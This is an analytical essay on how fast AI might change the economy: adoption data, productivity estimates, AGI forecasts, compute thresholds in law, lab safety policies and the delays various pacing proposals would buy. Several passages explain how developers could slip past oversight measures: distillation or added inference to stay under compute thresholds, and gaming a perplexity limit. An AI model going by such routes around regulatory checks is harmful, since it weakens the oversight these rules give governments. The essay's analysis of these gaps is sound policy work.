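If AI saves a firm $40 a task and an error costs $200, the firm can accept an error rate up to 20 percentage points higher than a person's. If an error costs $10,000, the limit is 0.4 points. A model with an error rate 10 points higher than a person's could take over the first job now. If that gap halved every year, the model would need another 4.6 years to reach the limit for the second job.

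Liability law affects who bears the cost of an AI system's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. A firm that is liable for its AI's mistakes will often pay someone to check the work, which uses up part of what it saves by using AI.

Regulators can stop a system that already works most of the time. California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the business a year later. In many professions, only licensed people may do certain things, such as prescribe a drug, so a more accurate model doesn't by itself replace them.

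Physical work limits how much AI can do without robots. If 40% of a job is physical, instantly automating everything else can raise output per worker to at most 2.5 times its current level. Robots also take time to build. If manufacturers made half a million capable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would need almost eight years to make 100 million.

Public consent matters both to building AI and to using it. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes heated opposition to the surge in US data center construction. When a town blocks a site, it reduces the supply of computing power. Demand for computing power also falls if patients or parents refuse to deal with a machine.

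Job losses may also not come until a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year. When the layoffs happen would then depend on the business cycle as well as on AI.

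Forecasters can't add these delays together, because some overlap. Suppose a hospital needs two years to train staff, three to get approval and four to replace its record system. It waits nine years if it does these one after another, but four if it starts them all at once. Better AI might also speed up the training and the new record system, though it can't make patients in a clinical trial recover sooner.

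### How much firms and workers use AI

According to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), 25.0% of US establishments use AI in some business function, and 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Growth in AI use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees.

If adoption rises by the expected 3.2 percentage points every half-year, half of establishments will use AI in about four years. But adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. If firms keep underestimating adoption by that much, reaching half will take a little over two years.

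Businesses have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, which took two decades to go from under 5% to half of factory power, but the comparison overstates the difference. A business counts as an AI user if it uses AI for anything, whereas the figure for motors is their share of the power factories used. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so comparing figures from before and after that change doesn't show how fast adoption has grown.

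Surveys of employees give a better idea of how heavily people use AI. Gallup found that 16% of US employees use it at work every day (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Another Gallup study put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that users are more likely than other workers to hold good jobs already, so comparing their pay or output with that of non-users would overstate what AI did for them.

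Even a substantial benefit to these users would be hard to see in national data. If the 16% who use AI daily saved a tenth of their hours and nobody else saved any, the workforce as a whole would save 1.6% of its hours. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Company profits are a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. But productivity can rise without profits rising, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

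Output per hour is the standard measure of productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, though quarterly growth is often volatile.

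Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Almost three years of the later period came before ChatGPT was released. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the faster growth probably reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

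### Building AI and using it

Building AI raises gross domestic product (GDP) by creating demand for chips, concrete and electricians. Using AI also raises GDP, by increasing how much people can produce in an hour. GDP growth during an AI boom therefore doesn't show that AI is doing anyone's work.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much building data centers has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP. He finds that the construction boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year.

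Rising share prices had a similar effect, because people spend more when their AI shares gain value. Adding this to the simulation brings the total to 0.6%. Furman left out any gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

A much larger number circulated a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure is the investment's arithmetical share of growth, and it doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without the investment. Furman noted at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower in that case, which would have helped other industries. The 2026 estimate addresses that question directly, but it could be too low because, as Furman warns in *What If?*, the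 Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

The same distinction applies to jobs. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above its usual trend, while companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. The layoff count omits jobs that firms leave unfilled, and it depends on the reasons employers give. Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, although AI did not become less capable between those months.

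Building AI infrastructure could raise GDP for years before anyone knows whether using AI is profitable. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that the buildout will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in past railroad or telecommunications booms. Output per hour in industries that buy AI is therefore a better test than GDP of predictions that AI will transform work.

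### Institutions or missing abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that better methods can arrive every few months, but people and organisations adapt more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

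The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason why AI hasn't automated office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity. A new employee picks up a firm's habits within months, whereas a model may need the same explanations every time. On this view, much of the apparent slowness in adoption comes from firms correctly judging that the models aren't good enough yet.

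If Patel's explanation is right, the use of a model that can learn on the job should spread quickly once it exists, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will face many of the same obstacles as today's models.

Software offers some evidence that institutions don't slow all adoption equally. Programmers face few legal restrictions and can test their work easily, and they have adopted AI quickly. Within a few years, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day. But Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that hospitals, courts and building sites are very different from software companies, and that these slower industries make up a large part of the economy.

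New firms could avoid some of the obstacles, since they have no old procedures to replace. Builders of new factories around 1900 had the same advantage, but electric motors still took about two decades to supply half of factory power. An AI company can open much faster than a factory, though it still has to win customers and obtain licences.

### Acemoglu's small gain

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. The formula is:

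productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

AI could do or help with tasks worth about 19.9% of the economy. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find this profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. Experiments suggested a 27% saving in labour costs, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying gives:

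0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate to about 0.5% because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Two of the inputs, the 23% and the 19.9%, now look low. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. Language models need less customisation, and the cost of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The 19.9% comes from ratings made before agents could finish whole projects. The 27% is harder to update, because results from workplace trials range from a loss of time to savings of about a fifth, while users claim much larger savings.

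The table shows how the result changes with other inputs. Only the first row is Acemoglu's.

| Tasks AI can affect | Share profitable | Labour saving | Gain over ten years | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 13.7% | 1.3% |

Productivity statistics aren't yet precise enough to distinguish between the upper rows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change more than four times the yearly gain in the first row.

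The last row describes a decade of growth that would be remarkable by ordinary standards but far below 30% a year. To get explosive growth, economists have to change the formula as well as the inputs. Acemoglu's formula treats AI as a cheaper way to do a given set of tasks. It leaves out AI that speeds up research or helps build more machines that do work, and the case for explosive growth depends on those two effects.

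### The case for explosive growth

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains this case with two equations. In an industrial economy, output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

output = A × F(K, L)

F stands for the way capital and labour combine. People can build more capital, but the number of workers grows slowly. Each extra machine therefore adds less than the one before, because there are fewer workers to run it. If AI and robots can do everything workers do, their number M simply adds to labour:

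output = A × F(K, L + M)

People can now build more of every input to production, so no scarce input slows growth. AI would also speed up research, which raises A.

A simple example shows how fast such an economy might grow. Suppose machines do all the work, each produces $50,000 of output a year, a tenth of them wear out annually, and the economy spends a quarter of its output on new ones. Then:

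growth rate = 0.25 × $50,000 / price of a machine − 0.10

If each machine costs $100,000, the economy grows 2.5% a year, about as fast as today. It grows 15% a year at $50,000 and 40% at $25,000. Explosive growth therefore requires machines to be cheap as well as capable, unless technology improves quickly enough to make up for a high price.

Sceptics can accept all this but reject the premise. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after AGI, while acknowledging that such robots will probably take more than five years. Until they arrive, physical tasks remain a bottleneck. The models that predict early explosive growth, including *GATE*, also assume that firms automate each task as soon as doing so is profitable. Land, energy and raw materials could become scarce too. Defenders reply that rapid research would produce ways around many shortages, and that an economy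 could grow explosively for a decade before hitting a limit.

It is also unclear whether automating AI research would be enough to start the process. METR (2025) found that some researchers expected this automation to transform the economy and others were sceptical, then surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). An AI company could make several years' progress in one year and still depend on customers, chip factories and builders working at their usual speed.

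Korinek suggests watching financial markets, since interest rates may rise when investors expect much faster growth. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save. But in Furman's simulation, interest rates rise because data center construction and rising share prices increase demand in an economy already at full employment. Higher rates could therefore mean that investors expect explosive growth, or only that data center builders are borrowing heavily.

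### Whether the experts forecast the same event

Published dates for the arrival of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

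In November 2026, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who had worked on *GATE* and is now at Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
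|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Same | Around 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |

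The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts' median dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast and multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The panel, Patel and Erdil use different definitions, but they also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Patel's standard is higher than the panel's (the best experts rather than the 90th percentile), so the difference in definition doesn't explain why his date is decades earlier. The panel's condition on cost makes little difference either, since a fivefold fall in price has recently taken about a year or less. Erdil's "full automation" may include physical work, which would make it harder to reach than the panel's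 AGI, yet his median is ten years earlier than the panel's.

Some of the disagreement may come from timing. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before most of the year's advances. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Patel says he changed his mind in the three months before November.

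None of these dates is a forecast of economic change. The panel's closest question to that used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's, compared with a roughly 20% chance of AGI by then. The panel evidently thinks AI could change society a great deal before AGI arrives.

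### Why compute seems to fit everything

Any two quantities that grow at steady rates, even unrelated ones, will form a roughly straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes. A forecaster who skips the argument about delays and fits a social outcome directly to compute will therefore often get a fit that looks excellent.

US business output, for example, has grown 2.7% a year since the end of 2019, while training compute has grown about 5x a year. Fitting output to compute gives a 3.9% rise in output for every tenfold increase in compute. Output would then double after compute had grown by about 18 orders of magnitude, which takes 26 years. This is simply the doubling time of an economy growing 2.7% a year, so the forecast contains no information about AI. Anything else that has grown steadily since 2019 would have fitted equally well.

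A better test would check whether output grew faster after years of unusually fast growth in compute, but there have been too few such years for a convincing answer. Researchers can instead compare industries. Goldman Sachs finds that outside manufacturing, industries with more AI adoption have weaker job growth. This comparison is more informative than a shared trend, but the industries also differ in other ways. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back even without AI.

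Economic change also affects compute, as it does in *GATE*. If customers buy more AI for any reason, AI companies earn more revenue and can afford larger training runs. Compute and adoption then rise together, even if the larger runs did not cause the rise in adoption.

Checking whether spending on compute or revenue came first doesn't solve this problem. Companies order chips years ahead because they expect revenue, so the spending can come before the revenue that motivated it.

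Forecasters also have a lot of freedom in dating a transition. Electrification could date from the first power stations in the 1880s, from about 1919, when motors supplied half of factory power, or from the productivity gains of the 1920s. Someone predicting AI's effects from this history could therefore justify any delay up to about forty years. The starting point for AI is just as flexible, since it could be ChatGPT in 2022 or the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012. A forecaster who picks the outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find one that compute seems to have predicted. Forecasters can prevent this by naming the statistic and its value in advance, as Matthew Barnett did with world output 30% above its previous peak.

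Finally, people act on forecasts. Investors bid up AI shares because they expected AI to become valuable, and by Furman's estimates the resulting spending added about as much to GDP as the data centers themselves. That spending would have occurred even if no firm had yet used AI productively. If investors lost confidence in AI's future value and construction also stopped, the simulation shows growth about half a percentage point lower the following year. Forecasts of job losses can reduce the losses they predict. Students who expect AI to take over translation may train for something else, so fewer translators would lose their jobs than predicted, even if the forecast was right about the technology.

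## Thresholds in law and company policy, and the delay they buy

Governments and AI companies respond to forecasts partly by setting thresholds. A law can impose requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a company can promise to put safeguards in place before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. Some people also propose thresholds that would slow AI development, and forecasters have begun to estimate how long the delay would be.

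### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | In force | Training compute | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
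| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also place the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that don't comply.

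California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every three months by default, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

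New York uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

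These laws require companies to give governments information about models above the threshold and to take some precautions. None of them forbids training such models, so they slow development only by the time the paperwork and testing take.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The EU's guidelines rely on this advance knowledge of compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, their rationale is that a large run requires planning and an allocation of chips in advance, so a provider can foresee that it will pass 10^25 FLOP.

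California wrote similar reasons into its law. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well. A developer can easily count its own operations, but outsiders' estimates are often wrong by a factor of three or more. If outsiders estimate that a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, they can't tell whether the model is above California's threshold.

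### What a fixed threshold misses

Better methods weaken a fixed compute threshold every year. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, another lab can match it two years later with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the thresholds in California and New York and barely above the one in Europe. If efficiency grows 10x a year, the same reduction takes about one year. The California legislature foresaw this problem, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require new legislation.

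A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate, the cost of 10^26 operations will halve about every 21 months, so more companies will be able to afford them. A threshold that once covered only the leading models will eventually cover many ordinary ones, while missing equally capable models that were trained more efficiently. The revenue test in California and New York keeps the heaviest duties off small companies, but it doesn't extend coverage to those efficient models.

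Another gap is that California's threshold counts the operations used to create a model but not those used to run it (inference). With enough extra inference, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on some tasks, although only the second is above the threshold. The user can supply the extra inference long after the developer has finished training.

The EU has partly closed the gap that distillation creates. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the compute used for the original model counts when the Commission decides whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. The guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for that decision. But counting the original model's compute works only if the Commission knows which model the developer distilled.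 A company that trains on a rival's published answers may not know how much compute the rival used.

The defence that compute is only a first filter is fairly strong for the EU, because the Commission can release a harmless model from the extra duties and designate a dangerous one below the threshold. California relies more on the threshold, because its definition of a frontier model makes no exceptions for individual models and the yearly review can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. In both places, the defence also works only if someone looks for capable models that used little compute, since their developers have no duty to report them.

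### Thresholds based on ability

In their policies, companies try to measure danger more directly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, called for stronger safeguards on models with certain abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had this ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before release for models rated "High", and also during development for those rated "Critical".

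Compute still determined when Anthropic had to test. The 2023 policy required new tests whenever effective compute had risen fourfold. The 2024 version required a full assessment after either a fourfold rise or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it quadruples in just over six months, so the two conditions would be met at about the same time. The rule also counted better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold doesn't. But it relied on Anthropic's own estimate of its algorithmic efficiency, which is far harder to check than a count of operations.

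Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, moved away from fixed triggers. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also dropped its promise to stop developing a model whenever its safeguards fell short, even if competitors kept going.

California's law gives such policies some legal force. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and comply with their own frameworks. However, they choose the thresholds themselves and can change them if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

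In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further, proposing a federal law that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to judge each model's risk, which is much harder than checking a number. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but expects contested decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

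### A contract that depended on AGI

The best-known commercial threshold was in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. The panel's confirmation would have ended OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft.

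The companies removed that condition in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. Greg Brockman's statement in September that AGI was here therefore had no effect on the payments. With large sums at stake, the two companies chose fixed dates over a milestone that a panel would have had to recognise.

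### If compute grows more slowly

The laws and policies above mostly leave the growth of compute alone. To see what a slowdown would do, Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of how compute affects METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can finish. They first assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function whose form they left open. They then assumed that labs improve efficiency by running experiments:

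yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means that finding new ideas gets harder more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Because compute has grown so fast, settling takes only months.

The third assumption is that labs keep splitting their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so both grow at the same rate. Slower compute growth then slows the growth of both C and A.

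Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can happen only if each percentage increase in effective compute raises the horizon by a fixed percentage. The result is a simple rule, with growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth / past compute growth

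For example, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share methods. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the horizon about 2.8-fold, and the slope was similar in both families. The gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

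The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and on the assumption that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards. On that path, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
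| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth drops suddenly to a fraction r of its former rate, then:

delay = (date on the old trend − date of the slowdown) × (1/r − 1)

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that AI would have reached at the start of 2029 comes one year late, and one due at the start of 2031 comes three years late. A milestone due before 2028 isn't delayed.

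With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns matter much more. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute shrink, as the levelling-off in their data suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

AI has already progressed faster than the trend behind these dates. That trend, with a doubling time of 7 months and one-month tasks in 2029, put one-week tasks in late 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached them by November 2026. The horizon has been doubling about twice as fast as before, but compute growth hasn't doubled. This is evidence against a strict proportion between the two growth rates, although METR's new and longer tasks may explain part of the speedup.

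The most important assumption is that experiments, not labour, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms rapidly without more chips. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, labour may matter more than it does in the model, and slower compute growth would cause shorter delays than the model predicts. The delays would be longer if better algorithms help mainly at larger scale.

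### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

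Lifland reports a much smaller effect from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think this slightly underestimates the true effect.

Later models lose very little from a six-week delay, mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can use the time to run experiments and improve existing models, and the next model can then benefit from what they learn. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14% more out of the same compute. At 10x a year, it gets 30% more. The next model still arrives later, but it is better than it would have been.

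In the scenario of Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, compute for both training and experiments grows more slowly for years. Each year at half the former growth rate delays progress by six months, so four such years delay it by two years. Anthropic's delay applies to a single training run and does not affect experiments.

The two estimates also come from models that treat AI labour differently. In the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so progress can continue quickly while a training run is delayed. Whitfill and colleagues leave that effect out. This disagreement about how AI research works explains part of the difference between an estimate in years and one in days, though a brief delay to one run would have a small effect in either model.

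The delay also achieves more than the 2 to 3 days measure. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it gets the full six weeks for that before pretraining starts. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow its progress for longer than delaying the run does.

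### Limits on research

A rule can delay later milestones substantially only if it slows research itself. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it to develop future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated both versions' effects on two milestones, assuming that the longer one starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the takeoff model from Lifland's group to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

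| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two milestones) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

During the wait, researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, they achieve in 60 days with the old model what they would have achieved in 50 with the new one, so the wait delays them by 10 days. Every generation has to wait, and each helps to build the next, so these delays add up. Each delay is also longer if AI improves a lot between generations. The total can therefore exceed the length of a single wait, as it does for the later milestones.

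Limiting research compute directly would cause a larger delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to independent audits, and shift compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Like the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied, the proposal would reduce experiments as well as training. It also depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work, and companies would have reason to blur that distinction.

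OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a limit based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms lower perplexity, so labs couldn't pass this limit unnoticed just by becoming more efficient, as they can with a limit in FLOP.

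Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could game it. They suggest it could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text less well but be nearly as capable. They would welcome a perplexity limit but prefer other measures.

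### Chip controls

Governments can also slow some developers by restricting their supply of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

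The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The Business Times (2026) reported this from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Each release could bring a larger improvement, so doubling the gap wouldn't necessarily halve the rate of progress. Moonshot could also make up some of the lost time by copying methods that other labs publish. If American labs are ahead, slowing Moonshot does little to delay the first dangerous model.

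Chip controls may instead determine how long American labs can slow down without losing their lead over Chinese models. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He supports three chip-control bills, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.
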